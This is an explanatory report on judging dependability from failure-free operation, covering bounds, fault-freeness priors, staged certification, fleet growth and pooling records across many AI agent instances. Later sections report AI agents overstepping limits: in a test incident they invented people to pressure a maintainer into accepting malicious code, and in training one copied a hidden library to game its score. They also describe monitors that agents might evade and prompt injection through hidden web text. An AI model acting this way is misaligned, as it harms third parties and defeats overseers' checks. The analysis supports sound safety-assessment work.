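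## From a past fleet to a larger future fleet

An owner who plans to expand a fleet needs to know how likely the larger fleet is to run through its next period without a failure. Suppose 1,000 units have each run for 3,000 hours without failing. By the 3/T rule, their failure rate is below one per million hours at 95% confidence. If the owner adds 9,000 units and runs all 10,000 for another 3,000 hours, the fleet will accumulate another 30 million hours. A rate just under the bound would produce about 30 failures in that time, while a rate far below it might produce none. The bound doesn't show which rate is more likely.

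### A prediction from operation alone

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems*, worked out the answer for an assessor with no prior preference among failure rates. Every rate r starts with equal weight. The chance of T failure-free hours is exp(-rT), so a clean record makes the weight of each rate proportional to exp(-rT). The weights have to add up to one over all rates, which gives a density of T × exp(-rT). For a known rate, the chance of m further hours without a failure is exp(-rm). Averaging this over the possible rates gives

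integral from 0 to infinity of T × exp(-rT) × exp(-rm) dr = T/(T + m)

The chance of no failure is therefore 50% over future exposure equal to the past exposure, and 1/11, or about 9%, over ten times that exposure. In the example, the owner's record supports SIL 2, but the enlarged fleet has only about a 9% chance of having no failures.

These percentages depend on what "no preference" means. If each rate r is given a starting weight proportional to 1/√r, which favours low rates, the chance becomes the square root of T/(T + m), or 71% for an equal period and 30% for ten times the exposure. Under either assumption, a clean record is weak evidence about a much longer period.

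### What a chance of no faults adds

Evidence other than operating experience can improve the prediction considerably. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, start from a probability p that the system has no fault that could cause the kind of failure in question. A system without such a fault never fails in that way. With probability 1 - p the system does have such a fault, and nobody knows how often it will fail, so they find the failure probability that makes the prediction worst.

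Let y be the chance that a faulty system gets through the record without a failure. If future operation is k times as long as the record, the chance that it gets through both is y^(1+k). By Bayes' theorem, the chance R of a clean future after a clean record is

R = (p + (1 - p) × y^(1+k)) / (p + (1 - p) × y)

R is close to 1 at both extremes. If y is near 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, so a clean record means the system is probably fault-free. If y is near 1, failures are so rare that the next period will probably be clean too. The worst case is in between, where the slope of R is zero:

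y^k × ((1 + k)p + k(1 - p)y) = p

For an equal period (k = 1), this is a quadratic equation with the solution y = √p/(1 + √p), so R = 2√p/(1 + √p). With p = 0.9, √p is 0.949 and R is 97.4%. For ten times the exposure, the equation has to be solved numerically, which gives y = 0.781 and R = 0.9066/0.9781, or 92.7%.

| Future operation as a multiple of the record | No prior preference | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
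|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | at least 97.4% | at least 99.6% | at least 99.96% |
| 1 | 50% | at least 82.8% | at least 97.4% | at least 99.7% |
| 10 | 9% | at least 59.6% | at least 92.7% | at least 99.3% |
| 100 | 1% | at least 51.6% | at least 90.5% | at least 99.1% |

As the future period gets longer, the guarantee falls towards p. With p = 0, it is zero for any record, however long.

The gain comes from p, which operation alone cannot supply. A clean record raises the chance that the system is fault-free to p/(p + (1 - p)y), but this is still about 90% if the record was very unlikely to reveal the fault. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore warn against carrying a result from one worst-case calculation into the next. Assuming the worst fault for an equal period gives a 94.9% chance of fault-freeness after the record, but assuming the worst fault for ten times the exposure gives only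 92.0%. Each new prediction has to start from the original p and the whole record.

They also warn that a prior can look pessimistic but give optimistic predictions. An assessor might set p at 0.9 and spread the other 10% evenly over all failure probabilities from 0 to 1, so that a faulty system would fail on half of all demands on average. After 1,000 clean demands, this prior gives a 99.99% chance of no failures in the next 10,000, compared with the guaranteed 92.7%. The clean demands easily rule out systems that fail so often, and the prior gives little probability to the faults that matter, which rarely cause failures.

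### Where the value of p can come from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest estimating p, the probability that a product has no faults, either from a developer's record of similar fault-free products or from the number of faults expected before verification and the share that verification catches. By the usual calculation for clean records, 29 comparable fault-free products would support p = 0.9 at 95% confidence. But nobody can be certain that the earlier products had no faults, only that they ran for a long time and passed close scrutiny without showing any. Strigini and Povyakalo outline a version in which p is the probability that the product's failure probability is very low, rather than zero, and they acknowledge that few organisations have the data to estimate p.

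A high p is most believable for a simple system. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter, describes systems in which a complex channel does the normal work and a simple one can bring the system to a safe state. In its example, the complex channel fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands, and the simple channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault. The chance that the complex channel fails and the simple one is faulty is then one in a million. Adding an allowance of 1 in 100,000 for causes that disable both channels brings the total to 1.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from those shared causes.

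### The staged argument for airliners

Aviation rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, put that combined life at 100 million to a billion flights. The Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights when they wrote, but flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000. Under the formula that uses operating experience alone, 1,000 failure-free flights give about a 1 in 62,000 chance that the next 62 million will also be failure-free.

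Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months of an aircraft type's operation, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in its whole life. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

For example, ten aircraft that each make four flights a day will make 7,300 flights in six months. With 1,000 clean test flights and p = 0.9, the worst-case formula gives at least a 93% chance of no catastrophic failure, compared with 12% from operating evidence alone. But certifiers would hardly accept a risk of up to 7% in the first half-year. With p = 0.99, the risk is at most about 0.7%, so p must be very close to 1 for the argument to work, even for a small first stage.

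If each stage then contained as many flights as all earlier operation combined, it would take 16 stages, or eight years, to get from 1,000 flights to over 62 million. With p = 0.9, the guarantee for each stage is 97.4%. Multiplying the 16 guarantees gives only 65%, but the chance of a clean record through all 16 stages is at least 90%, because the system has a 90% chance of being fault-free and a fault-free system never fails. The product is too low because each stage's guarantee is calculated for a different worst-case fault.

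Rushby and colleagues present this as an explanation of how aviation certification already works, and they propose to test it by asking certifiers whether they recognise the reasoning. They would also ask, for example, how many of 100 systems that met a given set of requirements would ever fail because of a flaw those requirements should prevent. Until someone collects those answers, the values of p are assumptions.

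There is another reason to keep the first stage small. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt on Arguments for High Dependability*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider a claim of one failure in a billion demands that is 99% likely to be correct. If the claim is wrong, the system could fail once in 1,000 demands. The upper limit on the risk at the next demand is then

0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 = about 1 in 100,000

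This is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. They give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of badly wrong safety assessments. Strigini (2025) recommends a backup claim that holds even if the main one fails. With a 10% doubt and a worst case of one failure in 100 demands, the risk is about 1 in 1,000. If a separate argument shows that the worst case is one in 10,000, the risk falls to about 1 in 100,000.

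### How fast a fleet can grow

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use the staged argument to set a limit on growth. They set the required chance of no mishap and calculate how much more the fleet can operate before the guaranteed chance falls below it. They call this amount the *confidence horizon* and express it as k times all past operation. The table gives the p needed for different values of k.

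| Next stage as a multiple of all past operation | p needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

An owner who needs 95% confidence may therefore operate three times as much in the next stage as before if they can justify p = 0.9, but only a fifth as much as before if p is 0.5.

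A larger fleet reaches a horizon measured in operating hours sooner. With k = 3, a fleet of constant size that has run for a year has a horizon of three more years. If a factory adds units at a steady rate, total operating hours grow with the square of time, so the horizon is √(k + 1) - 1 times the time elapsed. With k = 3, the horizon after one year of production is one more year.

Sudden jumps in growth are worse. In one of the paper's examples, five self-driving vehicles run for two years in a restricted setting such as a mine. With k = 5, their 120 vehicle-months of operation give a horizon of 600 vehicle-months, which would last five vehicles ten years. If the maker then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet reaches that horizon in about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month afterwards, the fleet takes more than 15 months.

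The formula from Bishop and colleagues also covers exponential growth, though they do not discuss it. If total operation doubles every four months, a k of 3 always covers two doublings, so the horizon stays at eight months however long the clean record becomes. With k = 0.2, the horizon is about one month.

A software fleet can grow even faster, because a downloaded program or an online AI model can gain a million running copies almost overnight. Suppose 1,000 copies have run for 90 days without a failure. With k = 3, the horizon is 270,000 copy-days, which a million copies would accumulate in about six and a half hours. This assumes that the copies fail independently. If every trigger reached all of them, only calendar time would count, and the horizon would be 270 days.

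Hardly anyone would believe that the machine-learning software in cars on public roads is free of faults, so for these cars Bishop and colleagues instead start from 80% confidence that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres. For a required confidence of 90%, this gives k = 3. One test car could run for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. These 13 car-months would then allow nine cars to run for another 4.3 months. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, they consider the approximation acceptable for the first 100 car-months. Beyond that, even the claimed rate adds noticeably to the risk, and the maker needs better evidence than p.

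### When a failure should stop the fleet

A single failure caused by a design fault reduces p to zero, which removes the guarantee for the next stage. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, because the usual response to such a failure is to take the product out of service. The owner then has three ways to resume operation: correct the fault and start again with a new product and a new p, show that the failure had another cause, or show that the fault causes failures rarely enough to accept. Operating experience alone gives little support for continuing unchanged. If all failure rates are considered equally likely beforehand, seeing one failure in T hours rather than none reduces the chance that the next T hours will be free of failures from 50% to 25%. For the next 10T hours, the chance falls from 9% to under 1%.

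This rule suits early stages but is too strict for a large fleet whose requirement allows some failures. If cars exactly meet a target of one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, the chance of an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres is 0.1%, so an accident that early is a strong reason to stop. By 70 million kilometres the chance is about 50%, so an accident is no longer surprising. Bishop and colleagues say their method does not cover this intermediate period, before there are enough accidents for ordinary statistics. They add that repairs to machine-learning systems may make the failure rate rise and fall without clearly improving.

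The owner also needs to know what kind of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They find that a log that doesn't separate these failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even if the analyst tries to use it cautiously.

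### New users and new conditions

A claim that a system has no relevant fault is easier to extend to new users than a failure rate, because it doesn't depend on how often each kind of demand occurs. Strigini and Povyakalo say that p, the probability that such a claim is true, can therefore still apply when a product is put to a new use, if the range of demands and the required responses stay the same. A claim about Ariane 4's software would not have covered Ariane 5, whose horizontal velocity was outside Ariane 4's range.

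The clean record transfers less easily, but an assessor can count part of it if the new setting is known to be no harder than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse, and wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 traffic scenarios. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence that it does is 84.4%, and adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios count as only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

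The 90% figure is based on a fall in the share of adverse scenarios from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. That fall supports the judgement but doesn't determine the number, because a car that has trouble with cyclists could still do worse in summer. The method also helps little when a maker expands from easy conditions to harder ones, as makers often do.

In that case, the limit on growth should apply to each kind of condition separately. Suppose 5% of a fleet's record comes from driving in snow, and the next stage will be as long as the whole record but half of it will be in snow. Based on total driving, the guarantee at p = 0.9 is 97.4%. For faults that appear only in snow, it is 92.7%, because the stage contains ten times as much driving in snow as the record does.

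## Adding up the record of many instances of one AI model

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At that rate, they would log 100 million agent-hours in about 139 days, while a million agents would take 100 hours.

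If no agent failed in that time, the total would be enough for SIL 3, provided all the agents had the same constant failure rate and were independent given that rate. But agents with the same model name can fail at different rates because their instructions, tools or servers differ, and developers may change any of these within weeks. One agent can also do far more in an hour than another, and many agents may be working on nearly the same task.

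### What counts as the same agent

Two copies of a deterministic program count as the same item if they fail on the same inputs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so one instance can succeed on an input where another fails. Two instances of an agent therefore count as the same item if they are equally likely to fail on any given input.

A model's name normally refers to its *weights*, the numbers that training produces. An agent's chance of failure depends on several other parts too.

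| Part of the agent | What it does | A change that affected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how likely each next word is | Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write more than Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | A limit on the length of answers made coding worse |
| Settings | Control randomness and how long the model reasons | Users found the agent less intelligent at a lower effort setting |
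| Memory | Holds earlier messages and reasoning | A bug deleted earlier reasoning |
| Tools and permissions | Determine what the agent can do | Open internet access let agents contact strangers |
| Serving software and hardware | Carry out the model's calculations | A routing error sent requests to the wrong servers |

The examples for the system prompt, settings and memory come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which explains why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, got worse in spring 2026. The API, which other companies' programs use to send requests directly to the models, was unaffected. Hours logged through the API would therefore have been no evidence about Claude Code during those weeks, even though both used the same models.

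The two-sentence change to the system prompt limited the agent to 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After the release, Anthropic removed individual lines of the prompt and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction after four days.

Researchers who compare model providers have proposed formal definitions of the item. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) defines it by model variant, provider, interface, context limit (how much text the model can take in), price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) uses the provider, model, product version, numerical precision, word-selection settings and region. Both definitions describe the service a developer rents, but a record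 for an agent also has to identify the system prompt, tools and memory the developer adds.

### The same weights on different servers

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and offers it through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and its own service. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in the serving software that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

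One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A pooled rate would have been far too high for a customer on Vertex AI and too low for many of Anthropic's direct customers.

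The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server usually stayed there. Suppose each session contains 50 requests and 0.8% of all requests go wrong. If the errors were independent, about a third of sessions would have at least one. If every session stayed on one server, the same error rate would mean that only 0.8% of sessions had any errors, but all 50 requests in those sessions would go wrong.

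Another fault, in the compiler for Google's chips, made the software drop the most probable next word from consideration. Engineers exposed the fault when they removed a workaround from December 2024 that had been hiding it. It occurred only with certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so one user's failure could depend on how many other people were using the server. Unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, also affected whether the fault occurred, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

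Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that recovers may still complete its task, so a log of completed tasks may not show the servers' errors.

Differences can be larger between companies that serve the same *open-weight* model, whose developer has published the weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to detect these differences. The tester sends the same prompts to the original model and to a provider, then counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same *token* (a word or piece of a word). If answers from the same source match much better than answers from different sources, the provider is probably running something different. In simulations with about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting a modified model.

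In summer 2024 the test flagged 11 of 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. If the test had a 5% risk of a false alarm for each service, it would flag one or two of the 31 by chance. Some flagged services differed from the original more than a different model would have.

Later work found similar differences. *DiFR* (2025) reports that five public services for Llama 3.1 8B scored very differently against a reference on the same 2,000 prompts, though possibly only because they formatted conversations differently. Different formatting would not be fraud, but a format that changes the answers can also change when the model fails. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the 2024 test to three services that claimed to offer well-known commercial models. The test distinguished one service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answers from the official ones. The paper warns that passing the test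 does not prove a service is faithful.

The *Token Arena* measurements covered 19 services for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Their accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. Six of the services used lower numerical precision, which reduces computing costs. On average, these six were 9 points less accurate on AIME and 5.5 points less accurate on the MATH-500 mathematics test. The MATH-500 gap is probably the better evidence, because AIME has only 30 problems and 9 points amounts to fewer than three of them. Gao, Wang and Yu also found no difference on simple general-knowledge tests, so a difference may not show up in a record of easy tasks.

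A service that is worse at mathematics does not necessarily behave less safely. But an assessor who wants to add up operating hours from two services has to show that their failure rates are similar, and a shared model name is not enough evidence.

### How long a configuration lasts

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, and Opus 4.7 followed 70 days later. Anthropic changed Claude Code's behaviour several times in between. The table divides the 70 days at the changes described in Anthropic's account. For each period, it shows what could be claimed from the record of 30,000 agents working continuously if none of them failed.

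| Period in 2026 | Days | What ended it | Million agent-hours | 95% bound per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February to 4 March | 27 | Lower default effort | 19.4 | 0.15 |
| 4 to 26 March | 22 | Start of the memory bug | 15.8 | 0.19 |
| 26 March to 7 April | 12 | Return to the old effort setting | 8.6 | 0.35 |
| 7 to 10 April | 3 | Fix for the memory bug | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 to 16 April | 6 | New system prompt and Opus 4.7 | 4.3 | 0.69 |

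Pooling all 70 days would give a bound of 0.06, but no single configuration has a record that long. There were probably more changes than these, because Claude Code's version number went from 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in the ten days after 10 April, and Anthropic's account covers only the changes that caused complaints.

Operating hours from before a change are evidence only about faults that carried over, but customers can lengthen a version's record by continuing to use it. Li and colleagues found that people were still using older open-weight models in late 2025, after newer ones had come out. They suggest that a company may keep a model as its standard choice once the model has passed the company's own tests. A customer who runs the weights on its own computers can also keep the serving software unchanged, while one who rents a service depends on the provider to do so.

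### Hours, actions, tasks and sessions

An agent-hour is a poor measure of exposure because servers run at different speeds. The services for gpt-oss-120B produced between 248 and 2,988 tokens a second, so an hour of writing on the fastest yields as much text as 12 hours on the slowest. If failures depend on how much the agent writes, moving it to a faster server raises its failure rate per hour, even though it is no more likely to fail over the same amount of text.

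The same record can also look much better or worse depending on the unit chosen. An automatic monitor checks every action of Anthropic's internal agents and can block it before it happens. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the monitor examined more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. If all these decisions came from the 30,000 agents, they took about 22 million agent-hours, and the monitor blocked an action about once every 1,000 agent-hours. If the average task took eight hours and no task had more than one blocked action, the monitor blocked an action in about one task in 130.

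The monitor handles each decision separately, so a decision is a natural unit for judging it. Someone who gives an agent a whole task needs a rate per task, because one bad action can ruin the task. The record should also include each task's length, since a task may take ten actions or ten thousand.

When earlier steps affect later ones, the best unit is the session, meaning everything an agent does before its memory is cleared. The memory bug in Claude Code shows why. The software was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of that session, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. A million sessions without a long pause would not have revealed the bug. It got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

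Some agents keep notes between sessions or read files that other agents have written. For these agents, the smallest independent trial is the whole group of sessions that share the notes or files, not each session.

### Repeated attempts at one task

Evaluators often run an agent several times on each task because its output varies. The extra attempts improve the estimate of how often the agent fails on that task but provide little evidence about other tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks ten times each without a failure. For those 100 tasks, the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. For new tasks of the same kind, the bound could be as high as 3/100, or 3%, because the agent might fail every time on some tasks and never on others.

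If there are failures, evaluators can allow for the repetition with a *clustered standard error*. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value. The ordinary formula treats every attempt as independent. The clustered version first adds up the deviations within each task:

standard error = √(sum over tasks of (sum over attempts of (y - average))²) / N

Here y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and N is the total number of attempts. If attempts at one task tend to fail together, their deviations have the same sign and add up to a large number before squaring.

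The next table applies this to 100 tasks attempted ten times each, with 100 failures in the 1,000 attempts. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.95 percentage points in every row.

| How the failures fall | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|
| At random across all attempts | About 0.95 points |
| 20 tasks fail on half of their attempts | 2.0 points |
| 10 tasks fail on every attempt | 3.0 points |

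In the last row, the 95% range for the failure rate on new tasks is about 4% to 16%, instead of the 8% to 12% that the ordinary formula gives. The record is then no more informative than one attempt at each of the 100 tasks. This is the same design effect as before, with the attempts at each task forming a group.

The groups should be larger when tasks resemble each other. Twenty programming tasks from the same project may all fail for the same reason, so an evaluator should treat the project as one group. The formula needs a reasonable number of groups. It also gives a standard error of zero when a record has no failures, and in that case the 3/n bound works better, where n is the number of groups.

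A *bootstrap* gives a similar result without a formula. The evaluator repeatedly draws new samples from the record and measures how much the estimate varies. Li and colleagues recommend drawing whole units that suit the quantity being estimated, such as measurement runs for speed or pairs of provider and model for compatibility. For agents, the evaluator would draw whole tasks with all their attempts.

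### The UK institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran seven models on a cyber security challenge 122 times in total. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet and the institute had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, so the count depends on whether the unit is an action or a run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused the code.

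One run in 12 had at least one of the 19 unsanctioned actions. If each run had contained 1,000 steps, the rate would be about one action in 6,400 steps, which sounds rare. Counting by run is better because an agent that has invented one false identity is much more likely to take another unsanctioned action in the same run.

Runs of different models should not be pooled. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.

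| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 13% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 7% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 14% |

The pooled bound of 14% is well below the share observed for Mythos 5. The chi-square test for poolability gives 13.3 for the three groups, above the threshold of 5.99, so it rejects a common rate.

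The bounds for single models assume the runs were independent, which is doubtful. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. AISI writes that the 19 cases "clustered into a few connected behaviours" and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. Some runs also shared a faulty task description, which made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore represent only a few independent events. To get independent runs, an evaluator would have to prevent agents from leaving anything that later ones can find.

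AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It tested the models without the filters normally used in public deployments, so neither 21% nor 8% is an estimate for ordinary customers.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers can learn more from a record with no failures if they also measure how close each test came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such measurements to predict what will happen when a model receives many more queries than it did in testing.

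1. The tester draws some queries, perhaps 1,000, from the same distribution as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. For each query, the tester estimates the *elicitation probability* p, which is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to sample many answers. A cheaper way, which Jones and colleagues used in most of their experiments, is to calculate the model's probability of giving one specific bad answer.
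3. The tester converts each p into a score s = -log(-log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
4. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above s should follow a straight line, a × s + b, with a negative slope a. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. The tester fits the line to the ten highest scores.
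5. In a deployment with n queries, the riskiest will be roughly the one whose score only a share 1/n of queries exceed. Setting a × s + b equal to log(1/n) gives its score, and from that its p.

The straight line implies that -log p shrinks by the same factor each time n increases tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a one in a million chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Then -log p (base 10) falls from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds.

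| Number of queries | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 16% |

Adding up the forecast probabilities for all 100,000 queries gives about a 10% chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once. After 1,000 clean answers, the 3/n rule still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 300 bad answers in 100,000. The forecast is much lower because it uses the measured probabilities and assumes the line continues beyond the tested range.

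Small errors in the highest scores have large effects on the forecast. If the riskiest of 1,000 queries had a chance of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1.7%. It would rise to about 6% if that chance were about three times higher, and fall to about 0.3% if it were about three times lower.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to predict the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to predict for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average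 error on the logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts were very far off.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether certain system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The predicted probabilities were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no system prompt in the test had made the unwanted answer more likely than not. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect its behaviour in more open situations.

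The method has an advantage over the 3/T rule because it does not assume that every query is equally risky. It still assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. People who want a harmful answer will adapt their queries to whatever works, and Jones and colleagues did not study this. Their queries for each substance also came from one model following one instruction, so they are probably more alike than queries from thousands of different people.

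The researchers checked their forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, because they had to run the larger set of queries to know the right answer. They expect the method to work for billions of queries too, but a fit to ten points is weak support for that.

### Arguing from earlier models

A developer or tester can also rely on the record of a model's predecessors, often without calculating anything. AISI did this when it gave agents open internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

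Operating hours with the earlier models could at best have shown what those models did with internet access. A more capable model may do things that its predecessors could not, so the same permission can lead to new kinds of failure. AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people. It had not told the agents to avoid this, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well.

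New models can also make a judgement obsolete within weeks. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Mythos Preview, released on 7 April 2026, scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on an index of AI capabilities. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, but this one took two. The scores are rough because the author read them off a graph.

### A billion monitored decisions

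Anthropic's record for August shows one blocked action in 47,000. According to Mint, Anthropic published the figures to give outsiders a better view of the pace of AI development. It has not used them to claim reliability, but someone easily could, and the record helps show what such a claim would require.

The published figures do not show which models, system prompts and tools the agents used, whether these changed during the month, or how the 21,000 blocked actions were distributed. If an agent retries a blocked action in slightly different forms, one problem can produce dozens of blocks. Counting the affected tasks would show whether this happened.

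A bigger problem is that blocks don't reliably measure failures, because the monitor may stop harmless actions and let harmful ones through. The rate of blocks could fall because the agents improved or because they became better at avoiding detection, and the total would look the same in either case.

Anthropic has a second automatic system that afterward reviews *transcripts*, the written records of agents' work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, or one to two in every 1,000, and people look at about 50 of the most serious cases. That works out to 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If they all came from the 30,000 agents, each transcript would cover only about three to six minutes of work, so a problem that developed over a day would be spread across hundreds of transcripts. The second system may also cover other agents, and then the transcripts could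 be longer.

The 50 human reviews a week add up to 2,600 a year. If the reviewers chose transcripts at random and found no problems, they could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 870 of all transcripts contained a problem. Reviewing the most suspicious cases is a better way to find problems, but it doesn't show how common they could be in the rest. A developer who wants to make a reliability claim needs a random sample as well.

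The developer could also measure how often the monitor misses a harmful action by planting some. If it caught all of 300 planted actions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share it misses would be 1%. If all 21,000 blocks in August had been genuine, at most about 200 harmful actions would have got through. The bound applies only to harmful actions that resemble the planted ones, and the developer can't plant kinds of misbehaviour it hasn't thought of.

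## When instances of one AI model fail together

Instances of one model share the same faults, but their operating records can be pooled only if each instance separately encounters the conditions that trigger them. AI agents can lose this separation in four ways, and each weakens a different part of a claim based on pooled hours.

| What connects the instances | Example | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|
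| The same input | Thousands of agents read one web page with hidden instructions | The number of independent trials |
| An update | The developer changes the weights for every instance | The assumption that the failure rate stayed constant |
| Communication | One agent tells others about a way to cheat | Independence given the rate |
| A shared disposition | All instances react alike to a new situation | The assumption that past behaviour is a guide to new conditions |

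### The same text for many readers

Agents read web pages, emails and files that other people have written. An attacker can hide instructions in this text, and an agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

Because models choose their words partly at random, not every agent that reads a hostile page will obey it. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of obeying. If 10,000 agents read the page in one day, about 100 will obey. Chance determines which ones, but the total will almost always be between 70 and 130.

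Repeated answers to one question also contain both chance error and shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Once a model's average error on each question was subtracted, the remaining errors in its separate answers had correlations between -0.01 and 0.03, about what independent sampling would produce. But collecting more answers does not change the average error on a question.

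A million clean readings of the same 100 pages therefore count as only 100 trials when the claim is about new pages, as with repeated attempts at one task. They provide no evidence about pages that an attacker has designed to make the model fail.

### How training spreads a discovery

AI developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which many instances attempt tasks, a program scores the results, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A trick that one instance finds can therefore become routine in every later instance, whereas ordinary software changes only when somebody edits it.

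OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on a July 2026 incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent got into the place where the library was stored, copied it and received a good score, which reinforced the behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the model that caused most of the trouble in the July incident, agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on.

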